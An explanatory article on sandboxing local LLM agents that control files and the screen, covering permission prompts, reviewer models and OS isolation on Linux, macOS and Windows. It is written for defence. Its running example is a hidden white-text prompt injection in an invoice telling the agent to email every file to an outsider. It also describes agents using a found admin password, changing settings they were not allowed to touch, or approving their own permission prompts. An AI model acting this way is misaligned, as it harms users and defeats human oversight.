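# Sandboxing locally run language models that use the operating system and the screen

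## What a locally run model is and how it reaches the operating system and the screen

A locally run language model runs on the processor or graphics card of the user's own computer, which also stores its weights, the numbers that training produced. The files are of ordinary size. In May 2025, the programmer Simon Willison published a one-line command that downloads a 3.2-gigabyte version of Google's Gemma 3 and serves it to other programs on the same machine. Such a model takes in text, and often images, and produces text, so it cannot open a file or press a key by itself. It can work as an office assistant only when other software carries out the actions described in its text, and that software also enables it to delete or leak files.

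This combination is usually called an agent. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) adopts Willison's definition of a large language model (LLM) agent: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." A sandbox sets limits on what a program can read, change or contact, and these limits are enforced from outside the program.

Sandboxes are older than personal computers. On the time-sharing machines of the 1970s, a hardware register set the range of memory a running program could access, and only a supervisor program could change the register. This protected customers from each other's programs but did little to protect them from harmful programs they ran themselves. The web made such programs a common problem in the 1990s. Browsers passed downloaded files to helper programs, which a malicious file could subvert, so researchers began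 to confine the helpers. Phones later made confinement standard. Android gives each app its own Linux user identity, and Apple also requires its App Sandbox for programs in the Mac App Store. Much desktop software from other sources still runs without a sandbox, including most agents.

### An invoice task

For example, a bookkeeper keeps forty supplier invoices as PDF files in a folder on her laptop. Her accounting program is an old desktop application that other software can control only through its windows. She asks an agent running on a local model to read each invoice, enter the supplier, date and amount in the program, and then email a summary to the firm's owner from her own account.

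The sender of one of the forty invoices guessed that software would read it. Below the total, they added an instruction in white text on the white page to attach every file in the folder to a message and send it to an address outside the firm. The bookkeeper can't see the instruction, but a program that extracts the PDF's text picks it up because extraction ignores colour. An agent that looked only at a picture of the page would miss the white text, though an attacker could use small grey print instead.

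### From text to action

The agent program, the software around the model, puts the bookkeeper's request into a list of messages and adds descriptions of the available tools. A tool is an operation the agent program offers the model, such as reading a file, running a command or clicking. Each description gives the tool's name, purpose and arguments. The agent program sends the messages and descriptions to the inference engine, which loads the weights and computes the model's output. Ollama, a widely used engine, listens for this input on port 11434 of the user's machine.

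The engine combines the messages and tool descriptions into one long text, and the model continues it. The format of a tool call in that continuation differs between models. The newest generation of models from the developer Liquid AI writes calls in XML, and the previous generation writes them in something close to Python. The engine llama.cpp recognises both formats and converts the call into a structured request with a tool name and arguments, which does not yet change anything on the computer.

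Ollama's sample code shows how a program handles a model's tool calls. The question is (11434 + 12341) × 412, and the tools are two small Python functions, one to add and one to multiply. The calling program runs the function named in the model's reply, appends the result to the messages and queries the model again, until a reply contains no tool call. Both functions run in an ordinary Python process that the user started.

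A tool that reads files works the same way. For the first invoice, the model's output names the file-reading tool and a path. The agent program calls the operating system's function for opening files. The kernel, the core of the operating system, checks whether the bookkeeper's account may read that path and, if so, returns the contents. The agent program then adds them to the message list beside her original request. When it reads the bad invoice, it adds the hidden sentence to the same list.

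Running a model locally therefore protects less than people may assume. It keeps the prompts on the laptop but doesn't limit the model's tools, and one of those tools can send the documents anywhere.

Pirch and colleagues compare this arrangement to an operating system. The model corresponds to an untrusted user, the tools to system calls (the requests programs make for services from the kernel), and the agent program to the kernel, which grants or refuses those requests. The comparison explains why a written rule such as "never send files to strangers" is weak protection. The rule is only more text in the prompt, and Pirch and colleagues point out that later text can override it. But the comparison also makes the agent program seem better protected than it often is. Hardware shields a real kernel from the programs it supervises, whereas an agent program often runs under the same user account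 as the commands it launches.

### How an agent sees and uses a screen

The bookkeeper's accounting program has no file-reading tool or command line, so the agent has to operate it through its windows. In the most general method, the agent program takes a screenshot and passes it to a model that can process images. The model outputs an action and a position, and the agent program produces the corresponding mouse or keyboard event.

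Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the documentation for its Claude models, lists 17 such operations, including taking a screenshot, clicking, dragging, typing and pressing key combinations. Claude runs on remote servers and does not connect to the desktop. The developer's program translates each of its requests into a real event, and a local model needs the same arrangement. The model gives positions as pixel coordinates in the screenshot. If the agent program shrinks the image before passing it to the model, it must scale the coordinates back up, or clicks will land in the wrong place. Typed text goes to whichever field has the keyboard focus at that moment, so it can end up in the wrong one.

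A screenshot also leaves out information about the controls it shows. In *Tactile*, Liu, Zhong and Shi (2026) give the example of the word "Send", where a screenshot doesn't show whether the word belongs to a button, whether the button is active, or what should change after a press. Operating systems already hold that information for blind and disabled users in the accessibility tree, a structured list of the controls in each window with their roles, names, values, states and positions. Screen readers turn it into speech. An agent program can read the tree through the Accessibility API on macOS, UI Automation on Windows and AT-SPI on Linux. It can also use these interfaces to act. If a button supports a native press action, the program can invoke the press directly, without positioning the pointer.

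The accessibility tree may contain nothing useful for remote desktops, image-only buttons or programs that draw their own controls, and some trees are out of date or misleading. Tests for agents that use the screen handle this problem differently. *OS-Omni* (2026) uses screenshots alone for its main results because some applications may not supply clean data. *DSAgentBench* (2026), which runs on Linux desktops, gives agents both the screenshot and the tree in its main experiments.

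Liu and colleagues measured how much the extra information helps, using their software layer, which uses the accessibility tree where possible, then text recognition, and the bare image last. OpenAI's coding agent Codex finished 50.0% of a set of macOS tasks within 100 steps with the layer and 41.1% without it. On tasks where the important controls exposed good accessibility data, the rate rose from 45.2% to 55.3%. Where the data were poor, it still rose from 27.8% to 33.3%, so text recognition and the layer's other features account for some of the gain. An old accounting program could have either good or poor accessibility data.

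All three methods give the model access to other programs, which matters for containment. A full screenshot includes whatever else is open on the screen, such as a mail window beside the ledger. Microsoft's *UI Automation Overview* describes programmatic access to most interface elements on the desktop, and Microsoft built the interface so that one application could read and operate the controls of others. Simulated input goes further, because even if a rule forbids the agent program to open a certain file, the agent can click "Open" in the accounting program, which then opens the file with its own rights.

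### Why the agent can read what its user can

The kernel checked the bookkeeper's account for permission to access the invoice folder, but not which program made the request or why. Miller, Yee and Shapiro, in *Capability Myths Demolished* (2003), call this ambient authority, meaning authority that a program exercises without selecting it. They compare it to a world without keys, where a door opens by itself for anyone deemed worthy. Unix file permissions work like that. A program names a file, and the request succeeds or fails without the program presenting a specific grant.

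Access lists name user accounts rather than programs because, according to Miller and colleagues, someone has to keep the lists current. Accounts change rarely enough for an administrator to know them all, while programs start and stop by the minute. Any program a bookkeeper starts can therefore open everything she can open: her tax returns, her private keys and the browser files that keep her logged in to the bank. In *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe local agents as programs that run with the full privileges of whoever launches them. macOS limits this access somewhat by asking the user before a program first opens certain folders, records the screen or controls other applications.

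Under the opposing rule, least privilege, a program gets only the access its task needs. Most sandboxes try to impose this rule on programs that would otherwise have ambient authority. Salaün (2026) writes in *Landlock* that the Linux kernel feature of that name aims to restrict "ambient rights" such as general access to files or the network. A program can apply the restriction to itself without administrator rights.

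*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a well-known failure of ambient authority from Hardy's time at the time-sharing company Tymshare. A compiler there had permission to write in its own directory so that it could record usage statistics. The directory also held the company's billing file. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing data were lost even though the compiler's code had no errors. Hardy's explanation was that the compiler held authority from two sources, its own licence and the user's, and had no way to specify which one to use. A confused deputy is a program in that position, with legitimate power that somebody else tricks it into using.

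The agent with the bad invoice is a closely related case. The bookkeeper gave it permission to read the folder and send mail, but a stranger wrote the sentence about the outside address, and the call to the mail tool doesn't record whose instruction the agent is following.

### Four ways to come to harm

Some damage will come from ordinary mistakes. The model may misread a 3 as an 8, or a dialog box may take the keyboard focus so that an amount ends up in the wrong field. Anthropic warns that Claude sometimes assumes an action worked without checking the result. An agent that repeats an entry after a slow save can pay a supplier twice. Small local models also make simpler errors, such as calling tools that do not exist. Liquid AI advises developers to expect such calls, offer three to eight well-described tools and cap the number of steps.

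Prompt injection is text in a document, web page or window that the model takes as an instruction, as in the bad invoice. It can work because the message list presents the bookkeeper's request and the stranger's sentence to the model as parts of one text, and only the model's training inclines it to obey the first and treat the second as data. Anthropic trains its models to resist prompt injection and scans tool results for suspicious text, but it still tells developers to keep Claude away from sensitive data and actions. How often these attacks succeed varies widely with the model and the setting.

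A model can also overstep its instructions with no attacker involved. Suppose the accounting program rejects an entry for a month already closed, and the agent finds the administrator's password in a nearby text file. Using the password would complete the task, but the bookkeeper never allowed it. A check that each click landed where the model intended would not detect the problem, because the model intended the unauthorized action.

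The fourth source is ordinary software bugs, which can cause harm even when the model behaves perfectly. Zhang and colleagues collected 446 published security advisories about the source code of OpenClaw, a popular local agent. They describe how a permission check may run after the action it was meant to stop, or how the agent program may resolve a file path to a place outside the sandbox. Such faults exist in all software, but an agent program also has access to the shell (the program that runs typed commands) and the user's stored passwords.

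Better training can reduce the first three kinds of harm but not the fourth. A limit enforced outside the model caps the damage from all four, as long as the limit works. The trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for a protection to hold. If only a sentence in the prompt protects the invoices, the trusted computing base includes the model, and one persuasive PDF can defeat the protection. If the kernel blocks the connection, the files stay where they are even if an invoice completely fools the model, but the kernel and its settings have to be right.

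### What the task needs

Applied to the bookkeeper's laptop, least privilege gives a short list of grants and a longer list of exclusions.

| Part of the computer | What the task needs | What the agent should never reach |
|---|---|---|
| Files | Reading the forty invoices | Other documents, private keys, browser data; changing or deleting invoices |
| Accounting program | Entering new invoices | Payments, closed months, user administration |
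| Email | One message to the owner | Any other recipient; the inbox, where password resets arrive |
| Network | A connection to the mail server | Every other destination |
| Agent program | Its normal operation | Its own permission settings and logs |

Following the planted instruction requires only reading the folder and sending mail, and the legitimate task requires both. Taking away everything in the right-hand column except the rule about recipients would therefore leave the theft possible. That rule is hard to enforce because file permissions don't cover email addresses, and a firewall that allows connections to the mail server allows messages to anyone through it. The accounting program poses the same problem, because entering an invoice and approving a payment may be two buttons in one window.

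Designers therefore disagree about where to enforce the limit on the agent. Some have the user approve or refuse each risky action before it happens. Others have the user's own operating system restrict which files and network destinations the agent's commands can access. A third group gives the agent a separate account, desktop or virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own kernel), where it can act freely on things the user is willing to lose. A fourth group withholds the shell and the screen and offers the model a few narrow operations, such as "email the summary to the owner", which a trusted program checks before carrying them out.

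## The case for asking permission before each risky action

File permissions and firewalls can't distinguish the email the bookkeeper wants from the one prompted by the malicious invoice, but she can. If the agent program shows her the recipient and the forty attachments before it sends anything, she will remember that she asked for a summary to be sent to the owner, and she won't recognise the address. No file on the laptop lists who should not receive the invoices, because it didn't occur to her that anyone would try to get them.

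One reason for an agent to ask permission before each risky action is that only the user knows what she meant. This is true even when there is no attacker. A bookkeeper's agent might find the administrator's password and be able to use it to reopen a closed month in the accounts. No general rule can settle whether it should, because the bookkeeper would agree on some days and not on others. Unlike a rule written in advance, a question also lets her see the actual recipient or amount before she decides, so she doesn't have to foresee every case.

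Asking permission before each risky action need not interrupt the user often. Suppose an agent reads forty invoices, records them, and sends an email about them. Reading the invoices changes nothing, and the user can check the new entries before anyone pays them. Only the email leaves the machine, so an agent that asks before sending messages interrupts her once.

Asking also needs hardly any new software. Before the agent program runs the function named in the model's reply, a few lines of code can print the function's name and arguments and wait for a yes. Anthropic's kit for building agents has a place for this code. The agent program checks each tool call against the rules that forbid actions, then the current approval mode, then the rules that allow actions. If none of these decides whether to allow the call, the program calls the developer's function, which can show the user a prompt.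 The kernel stays the same, and the old accounting program works as before. Anthropic called asking before every file write and shell command a "safe default" in *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), though it was announcing a way to ask less often.

### The five parts of a permission

A permission specifies who may act, which operation they may perform, on which object, for how long, and how the user can revoke it. Zed's *Sandboxing*, the documentation for a code editor with a built-in agent, describes prompts that cover most of these details. A prompt names a network host or a folder and includes a reason, which the agent must provide. The user can grant the request for one action, for the rest of the conversation, or permanently, and can delete permanent grants from a settings file.

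For the bookkeeper's summary email, a complete permission would look like this:

| Part | Permission for the email | What a looser choice would allow |
|---|---|---|
| Who | The agent program, during this task | Any program she starts could send mail |
| Operation | Sending | The agent could also read the inbox |
| Object | The summary, to the owner, with no attachments | The folder could go to a stranger |
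| How long | One message | Next month's bad invoice could use this month's permission |
| Revocation | She can cancel until the message leaves | The grant could stay in a settings list after she forgets it |

One overly broad permission can undermine otherwise careful restrictions. Zed warns that if a user grants write access to the whole home folder, the sandbox will not stop the agent from adding a malicious login key there.

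Revoking permission stops only the agent's future actions. The bookkeeper can withdraw its access to the folder, but she can't recall a message it has already sent. For operations she can't undo, permission that expires quickly protects her better than permission that is easy to revoke.

### What the operating system asks

On macOS, an agent that works through the screen needs screen recording permission to see and accessibility permission to click and type. For screen recording, Apple's *Mac User Guide* describes a dialog with the answers "Allow", "Allow While Using the App" and "Don't Allow". For accessibility, the user has to open the system settings and turn on the permission for that program, according to Apple's *Allow accessibility apps to access your Mac*, so a single click on the alert isn't enough.

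Accessibility permission sets which program gets access and what it can do, but not which apps it can do it to. Screen readers have to work in every window, so the interface they use has to reach every window. MacStories, in *OpenAI's New Codex App Has the Best 'Computer Use' Feature*, explains that a program with this access can read the accessibility tree of any app open on the Mac. It can also operate those apps, so an agent without access to the address book can open the Contacts app and read the names in its window. Apple warns users that this control also gives an app access to their contacts, calendar and other information. If a bookkeeper grants the permission so that her agent can type an invoice into the accounting program, the agent can also read and operate her mail and her browser.

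The user may also grant permission to a different program than they expect. Anthropic tells people who run its coding agent, Claude Code, from the command line to check that their terminal app is listed under screen recording permissions. The permission belongs to the terminal, so other programs started from it may also be able to record the screen. Anyone who launches a local agent from a terminal has the same problem.

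Linux desktops split permissions more finely. They use portals, which are desktop services that control a program's access to resources such as files, the screen or the keyboard, and that usually show the user a dialog. Portals were originally for sandboxed programs, but any program can use them, according to ArchWiki's *XDG Desktop Portal*. Flatpak's *Remote Desktop* documents an interface in which a program opens a session and requests access to the keyboard, the pointer, the touchscreen or a combination. The user chooses in a dialog which devices to allow, and the program can then send events only for those devices. Seeing the screen takes a separate request, in which the user picks a monitor or a window to share, as Stavracas Neto describes in *Introduce screencast session restore*.

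The permission can end with the session, last as long as the program runs, or last until the user revokes it. If she lets it persist, the portal gives the program a token that restores the session later. Each token works once, and the program receives a new one each time a session starts. But the input permission covers devices rather than individual apps, so even if the bookkeeper shared only the accounting window, the agent's keystrokes would still go to whichever window had the focus.

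The portal also has to work correctly. *Remote desktop restore token is given when restore is unchecked* (Szczygieł, March 2026) reports that the portal for KDE, a Linux desktop, issued a restore token even if the user had cleared the box for restoring the session. KDE's developers fixed this fault in version 6.6.6.

Microsoft is adding consent prompts for agents to Windows. Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) describes a preview in which an agent running in a separate workspace can request access to six folders in the user's profile, including Documents, Downloads and Desktop. For each agent, the user chooses "Allow always", "Ask every time" or "Never allow", and can change the setting later. A single choice covers both reading and writing in all six folders. The invoice task only requires reading one folder, so the bookkeeper has to grant far more access than the task requires.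 If she starts an agent program under her own account, outside the workspace, it can open her folders without this prompt.

*Securing AI agents on Windows* (Microsoft, 2025) adds that the company's own agent, Copilot Actions, may ask for further approval before sensitive steps. This second request could let the user catch the planted instruction, because it comes after the agent has read the invoice and shows what the agent is about to do with it.

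### When an agent program stops to ask

Operating systems mostly ask the user for permission when a program first tries to use a resource. Agent programs can ask before each action, and they offer modes that set how often they ask. The best documented modes belong to commercial agents with remote models, but the permission check runs on the user's machine, so developers of local agents can copy it.

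In Manual mode, Claude Code asks before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. Another mode, which Anthropic recommends to people who would rather review changes afterwards, accepts edits inside the working folder but still asks about edits elsewhere. It also automatically approves several common file commands inside the folder, including the one that deletes files. A programmer with saved versions can usually recover from a deletion, but the bookkeeper might lose an original invoice without being asked.

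In Claude Code, "never ask" can mean refusing every call that would otherwise produce a prompt or running nearly all of them, depending on the mode. OpenAI's Codex avoids this ambiguity with two settings, which *Agent approvals & security* explains. The sandbox mode limits what commands can reach, and the approval policy determines when Codex must stop and ask. Under the "untrusted" policy, Codex runs only known-safe read operations without asking. Under "on-request", it works freely in its folder and asks before it edits files elsewhere or uses the network. Under "never", the outcome depends on the sandbox. Codex can only read in a read-only sandbox, but with no sandbox it can do anything the user can. For folders without version control, which would normally include a folder of invoices, Codex recommends the read-only sandbox with approval prompts.

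A sandbox makes permission prompts more useful because it separates the actions that need approval from those that don't. It also limits an action after the user approves it, which a prompt alone can't do. If a user approves a command that runs a script, she approves everything the script does, though the prompt may show only the script's name.

Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* explains that Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands, while the built-in tools for reading and editing files run outside it and follow permission rules. A sandbox setting that blocks shell commands from reading a folder therefore doesn't stop the file-reading tool from reading it.

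### Permission for one app at a time

The effect of a click depends on the window that receives it, so a permission for screen use has to specify which app the agent may use. The macOS accessibility permission doesn't specify this, and agent developers have added their own prompts. Codex asks before it uses an app, and the user can answer "Always allow", which adds the app to a list that the user can edit later. According to OpenAI's *Computer Use*, the macOS permissions let Codex see and operate apps, while Codex's own approvals determine which apps it may use. The feature began on macOS and reached Windows on 29 May 2026, according to Vaughan (2026) in *Codex Computer Use on Windows*.

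The operating system doesn't enforce the user's choices about which apps the agent may use. If a bug in the agent program let through a click on an app the user had refused, macOS would carry it out, because the program's accessibility permission covers that app too.

Anthropic's *Desktop application* describes three levels of control over apps, which the user can't change. Claude can view browsers and trading platforms but not operate them. In terminals and code editors, it can click and scroll but not type. It has full control of every other app the user approves. Anthropic wants these limits to steer Claude towards its dedicated tools for browsing and running commands. The typing restriction also prevents Claude from using a terminal to get around the approval rules for its shell tool. An approval normally lasts for one session, and the desktop app hides other windows while Claude works.

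The accounting program is in the full-control group, so approving it allows payments as well as new entries. Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork* also warns that an action in one app can affect another. For example, a link Claude clicks in an approved mail program may open in Chrome, even if the user never approved Chrome. Anthropic strongly advises against using the feature to manage financial accounts, which may rule out part of a bookkeeper's work.

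An agent that controls the mouse could also answer its own permission prompts. Both companies try to prevent this. OpenAI doesn't let the feature operate Codex itself or a terminal, or approve the computer's security prompts. Anthropic keeps the terminal window that runs Claude Code out of Claude's screenshots. The user can press Esc to stop Claude at any time, and the software intercepts that key so that a prompt injection can't use it to dismiss a dialog. A local agent needs similar precautions, because it can click "Allow" if its permission prompt is an ordinary window on the desktop it controls.

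### Choosing a file as the grant

Many permission prompts ask users to confirm a decision they have already made. Someone who presses a camera button has decided to use the camera, so a dialog about camera access adds little. *User-Driven Access Control* (Roesner, Kohno and colleagues, 2012) proposed that the system treat the press itself as permission. Each resource supplies a small control, called an access control gadget, that programs can embed in their windows. When the user presses the gadget, the system gives that program access to that resource.

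The system has to identify what a click refers to. If it granted the first request after any click, a malicious program could submit its own request before the intended program does. A gadget prevents this by tying the click to one resource. *AUDACIOUS* (Ringer, Grossman and Roesner, 2016) later adapted the approach to unmodified operating systems.

A sandboxed program's file dialog works on the same principle. The program can't read the documents folder, so it requests a file. The system shows a dialog from outside the sandbox, and the program gets access only to the file the user chooses. The Linux file chooser portal is a current example.

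The bookkeeper could start the task by selecting the forty invoices in such a dialog. Her selection would determine which program gets access and to which files, and her tax returns would stay out of reach without her being asked about them. She could choose the owner's address from a system list in the same way. This works less well for needs that come up later, because she must come back and choose another file if, for example, the agent has to compare a bill with last year's.

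For the dialog to protect the files, the program must also have no other way to reach them, and a person must make the choice. The dialog protects nothing if the agent already runs with the bookkeeper's full access. An agent with accessibility control could make the selection itself unless the system rejects simulated clicks in the dialog.

### A second model as the reviewer

The invoice task needs one question, but long programming tasks can need hundreds. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI. The sandbox allowed 9,280 of them, and the other 720 would each have interrupted a person. OpenAI now offers to send such requests to a second model instead. Trębacz and colleagues prefer a separate reviewer because the main agent's job is to finish the task, which creates pressure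 to treat an approval as an obstacle, while the reviewer only has to decide whether a particular action should run.

According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer model receives the exact request and a shortened transcript with the user's messages, the relevant tool calls and their outputs, but not the main model's hidden reasoning. The reviewer considers the user's intent, the security policy and the likely damage. Low-risk and medium-risk actions can proceed if the policy allows them. High-risk actions also need enough authorization from the user, and the policy denies critical-risk actions. In the illustration, the reviewer approved 713 of the 720 requests. After a refusal, Codex passes the reasons to the main agent and tells it not to seek the same result by a workaround. Three refusals in a row end the agent's turn.

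Claude Code's auto mode doesn't depend on a sandbox in the same way. It allows most reading, and edits in the working folder, and sends nearly everything else to a reviewing model. When Claude Code makes the review request itself, it sends the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the tool calls that do more than read. It leaves out the tool results, so text in a file or web page can't reach the reviewer directly.

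In the case of the bad invoice, a reviewer without tool results would see a request to email a summary to the owner, followed by a call that sends forty files to someone else. The mismatch is clear even without the hidden sentence. A reviewer with tool results might also see that sentence and recognise the attack, but the sentence could mislead it instead. Trębacz and colleagues report that their own test attacks misled Codex's reviewer into approving some commands. Removing the results also has a drawback, because the legitimate reason for an action may be in a document that the reviewer can't see.

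Both reviewers can infer what the user meant only from what she wrote. If the bookkeeper writes "don't send anything until I've checked it", the auto mode reviewer will treat this as a reason to block the email. But Claude Code doesn't store her instruction as a rule. The reviewer rereads it in the conversation at each check, so the limit can be lost when Claude Code shortens a long conversation. To lift a block, the user has to name both the operation and its target. In Anthropic's example, "you can force-push", which permits a command that overwrites shared code, has no effect unless she also names the branch. The approval covers one action unless she says it should last.

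Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced the new default for individual and team plans in August, after a study in which the mode's reviewer caught far more planted dangerous commands than paid testers did. If the reviewer blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Codex still sends requests to the user by default. Even with automatic review turned on, OpenAI has the user approve each app for screen use.

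A reviewer is harder to add to a local agent. If it runs on a remote server, it receives the tool calls, which contain the suppliers and amounts that the bookkeeper may have chosen a local model to keep private. If it runs on her laptop, it shares memory and processing time with the main model and will probably be small. In OpenAI's tests, Trębacz and colleagues found that more powerful models were better at recognising risk and working out what the user intended.

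## The case for restricting the commands a model runs on the user's own system

The bookkeeper and a small reviewing model on the bookkeeper's laptop will both sometimes approve an action they should have blocked. A process sandbox doesn't depend on their judgment. Before the task starts, someone lists the files and network destinations that the agent's commands may use. The operating system blocks access to all others, however reasonable a command looks.

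Microsoft argues in *Microsoft Execution Containers*, its October 2026 announcement of a sandbox for agents on Windows, that "an agent cannot be its own security authority." In its example, a developer asks an agent to update a website. The agent may read the live server's settings to learn how the site runs, but the developer doesn't want it to change them. It might still decide that changing a setting is the quickest way to finish. A read-only rule on the settings file would prevent the change. Training the agent to resist prompt injection wouldn't, because nobody has attacked it and its plan makes sense for the task.

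The limit also has to be somewhere the agent can't change it. Microsoft assumes that an agent will eventually do the wrong thing, with or without an attacker, and warns that a control within the agent's reach is "just one tool call away from being bypassed". For example, a list of forbidden commands offers little protection if the agent can edit the file that contains it.

Supporters of this approach also want the agent to use the person's real files and programs. In *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, Wiesen writes that when he joined OpenAI's Codex team in September 2025, Windows users had to either approve nearly every command, even reads, or give Codex full access. He considers Windows Sandbox, a disposable virtual machine that Windows already offered, a much stronger barrier. He rejected it because Codex has to work with the user's actual files and tools,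 and a disposable desktop would need setup and a connection to the real one. Windows Home also doesn't include it. Bolin (2026), in *Inside the Codex sandbox*, describes the same aim of running commands on the user's machine, within limits the user controls, for macOS, Linux and Windows.

For the bookkeeper, this means the invoices stay in their folder and the agent uses the PDF software she already has, so she doesn't have to copy anything to another machine and back.

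Holloran (2026) argues in *Sandboxing Coding Agents* that the sandbox has to limit both files and the network. If a command can use the network freely, it can send out every file it can read. If it can write anywhere, it can add a line to a script that the user's account runs at the next login, and that script will run outside the sandbox with full network access. Holloran also requires keeping passwords and keys out of the sandbox.

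### How Linux confines a command

On all three systems, the agent program starts each command with reduced permissions, and every program the command starts inherits them. If the model writes a Python script that launches a mail program, the mail program runs under the same limits as the script. The kernel applies these limits, so the agent program doesn't need to analyze the script.

Linux combines several features to limit what a command can do. A namespace gives a process its own version of something that programs normally share, such as the file tree, the list of running processes or the network connections. Bubblewrap is a small program that creates namespaces. The agent program passes it a list of folders, and bubblewrap assembles a file tree from them, with some folders writable and others read-only. The command can't see folders that aren't on the list. It also has no route to the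 internet if it runs in its own network namespace.

Seccomp is a kernel feature that filters system calls. Once a process installs a filter, the kernel checks each later call against it. The filter can check which call the process makes and the numbers it passes, but it can't follow a pointer into the process's memory, where file names and network addresses are stored. Seccomp can therefore block all new connections, but it can't allow connections to the mail server while blocking those to an unknown server. It also can't protect one folder while leaving another open, so sandboxes combine it with other mechanisms.

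According to OpenOxide's *Platform Isolation*, Codex first runs bubblewrap to set up the namespaces. A helper inside them then sets a flag that stops the process and its children from gaining new privileges, installs the seccomp filter, and replaces itself with the model's command. Bubblewrap has to run before the helper sets the flag because some installations give bubblewrap extra privileges, which the flag would take away.

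Landlock, the kernel feature that lets a program restrict itself, controls file access without namespaces. A process gives the kernel a set of rules, such as allowing reads in one folder and writes in another, and can't loosen them afterwards. The tax returns would still be in their usual place, but the kernel would block the process from opening them. *Codex CLI Sandbox Internals* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that Codex falls back on Landlock when bubblewrap is unavailable, and describes Landlock as lighter and less comprehensive. Landlock needs Linux 5.13 or later. Newer kernels also let it restrict network connections, but only by port number, so it can't distinguish one web server from another.

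Some Linux systems restrict the creation of namespaces because it exposes parts of the kernel that ordinary programs couldn't otherwise reach. On Ubuntu 24.04, a user may have to load an extra security profile before bubblewrap works, according to OpenAI's *Sandbox*. OpenAI recommends this over turning off Ubuntu's restriction entirely, which would also work but would remove a protection from every program on the machine.

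### How macOS confines a command

The macOS kernel has a built-in sandbox called Seatbelt. The agent program writes a text profile listing the permitted operations and starts the command through the system tool sandbox-exec. Codex's profile denies any operation it doesn't explicitly allow, so leaving out the network rules blocks network access. If the user has set up a proxy, the profile allows connections only to the proxy's ports on the same machine (Vaughan 2026, *Inside the Codex Sandbox*).

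Because the profile is only text, Codex can generate a different one whenever the policy changes. Wiesen contrasts this with his Windows design, where changing the policy can require slowly rewriting permissions across a large folder.

Outsiders have little official guidance on how to write a sandbox-exec profile. Willison called the tool "grossly under-documented" when he looked for Codex's sandbox in April 2025. Developers have to test a rule to find out what it permits. OpenAI provides a command that runs any program under the Codex sandbox and, on macOS, can log the operations the system refused.

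### How Windows confines a command

Windows attaches an access token to every process. The token identifies the user and the user's groups, and each file has a list of the identities that may open it. An AppContainer adds an identity for the program itself. A file's list must then allow both the user and the program, so the program loses most of the access it would otherwise get from running under the user's account.

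Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC) uses this mechanism by default on Windows. *MXC Internals* (Holmwood, 2026) traces the steps through the source code that Microsoft published in June. MXC registers an identity for the container and attaches capabilities, which are named permissions for whole classes of access. One of them, "internetClient", permits outgoing connections. When MXC controls the network through capabilities, it adds "internetClient" only if the policy allows network access.

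MXC then creates the command's process in a suspended state, with a fresh set of environment variables so that it doesn't inherit passwords stored in the parent's variables. Before letting the process run, MXC places it in a job object, a Windows feature that applies common limits to a group of processes, so the command is limited from its first instruction.

The job object matters most for an agent that uses the screen. Depending on the policy, it can stop a process from reading or writing the clipboard, using windows of programs outside the job, switching to another desktop, or injecting simulated keystrokes and clicks. Only newer builds of Windows support the limit on simulated input, so MXC omits it on older builds to keep the kernel from rejecting the whole request.

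A stricter setting blocks graphical system calls. Win32k, a large part of the Windows kernel, handles windows, drawing and input. If the policy denies graphical access, the kernel refuses every call into win32k from the start, so the command can't open a window or exploit a bug in that code. Some ordinary tools need these calls, though. Crabbox, which can run commands under MXC, requires the user to allow Windows interface access before it will use PowerShell, the standard Windows shell.

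OpenAI considered AppContainer for Codex and rejected it. According to Wiesen, AppContainer suits apps whose developers know in advance what they will need, whereas Codex runs shells, Python, Git (a program that tracks versions of code) and any other program the model calls. His objection is strong for a coding agent but weaker for the invoice task, which needs one folder and a PDF reader every time.

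Wiesen's team also considered integrity labels, which rank programs and files by trust and stop less trusted programs from writing to more trusted files. Codex would have run at the low level, and the setup would have relabelled the working folder to match. But any other low-trust program could then have written to that folder too.

The team settled on write-restricted tokens. Windows normally checks whether the user may write to a file. With a write-restricted token, it also checks whether at least one identity on a second, shorter list may write to it. Codex creates an artificial identity for its sandbox, puts it on that list, and gives it write access to the working folder. A command that tries to change a file in the bookkeeper's tax folder passes the first check but fails the second. The second check doesn't apply to reading, so this mechanism doesn't stop a command from reading the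 tax returns.

Blocking network access was harder. The first version changed environment variables so that Git and other common tools sent their traffic to a dead address on the same machine. That stopped tools that used the variables, but a program could ignore them and open its own connection. Wiesen called this protection "advisory". He wanted to use Windows Firewall instead, but a firewall rule can't single out a process by the artificial identity in its token, so a rule against Python would have blocked every Python program on the computer.

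On Windows, Codex now creates two extra local users, one for offline commands and one for commands with network access, and the firewall blocks all outgoing traffic from the offline user. The setup needs administrator rights. Windows keeps each user's profile private from other users by default, so the setup also has to give the new users permission to read the real user's profile. The separate accounts are there to control network access, and Codex deliberately restores most of the read access they would otherwise remove.

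### Letting only chosen hosts through

A command without network access can't send data to an attacker, but it also can't download software or send mail. Egress control limits where a program can send data, usually in two steps. The operating system blocks the command's direct connections. A proxy, a program that makes connections on behalf of others, then runs outside the sandbox and accepts requests only for permitted hosts.

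Codex starts its proxy on the loopback address, which programs use to reach others on the same machine. It then sets environment variables that give each command the proxy's address (Vaughan, 2026, *Codex CLI Network Proxy*). Similar variables failed to protect OpenAI's first Windows version. They work here if the operating system blocks every other route, because a program that ignores them then gets no connection.

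The network and proxy settings are easy to confuse. In the configuration that OpenAI documents, turning on one doesn't turn on the other. A user who enables only the network, perhaps for one download, gives commands unrestricted access to the internet.

When the proxy is on, the list of allowed hosts starts empty. A rule can name one host or all the subdomains of a site, and deny rules override allow rules. The proxy also blocks addresses on the user's machine and private network unless the user makes an exception. On a laptop running a local model, this stops sandboxed commands from reaching the inference engine's port and any other service that trusts local programs.

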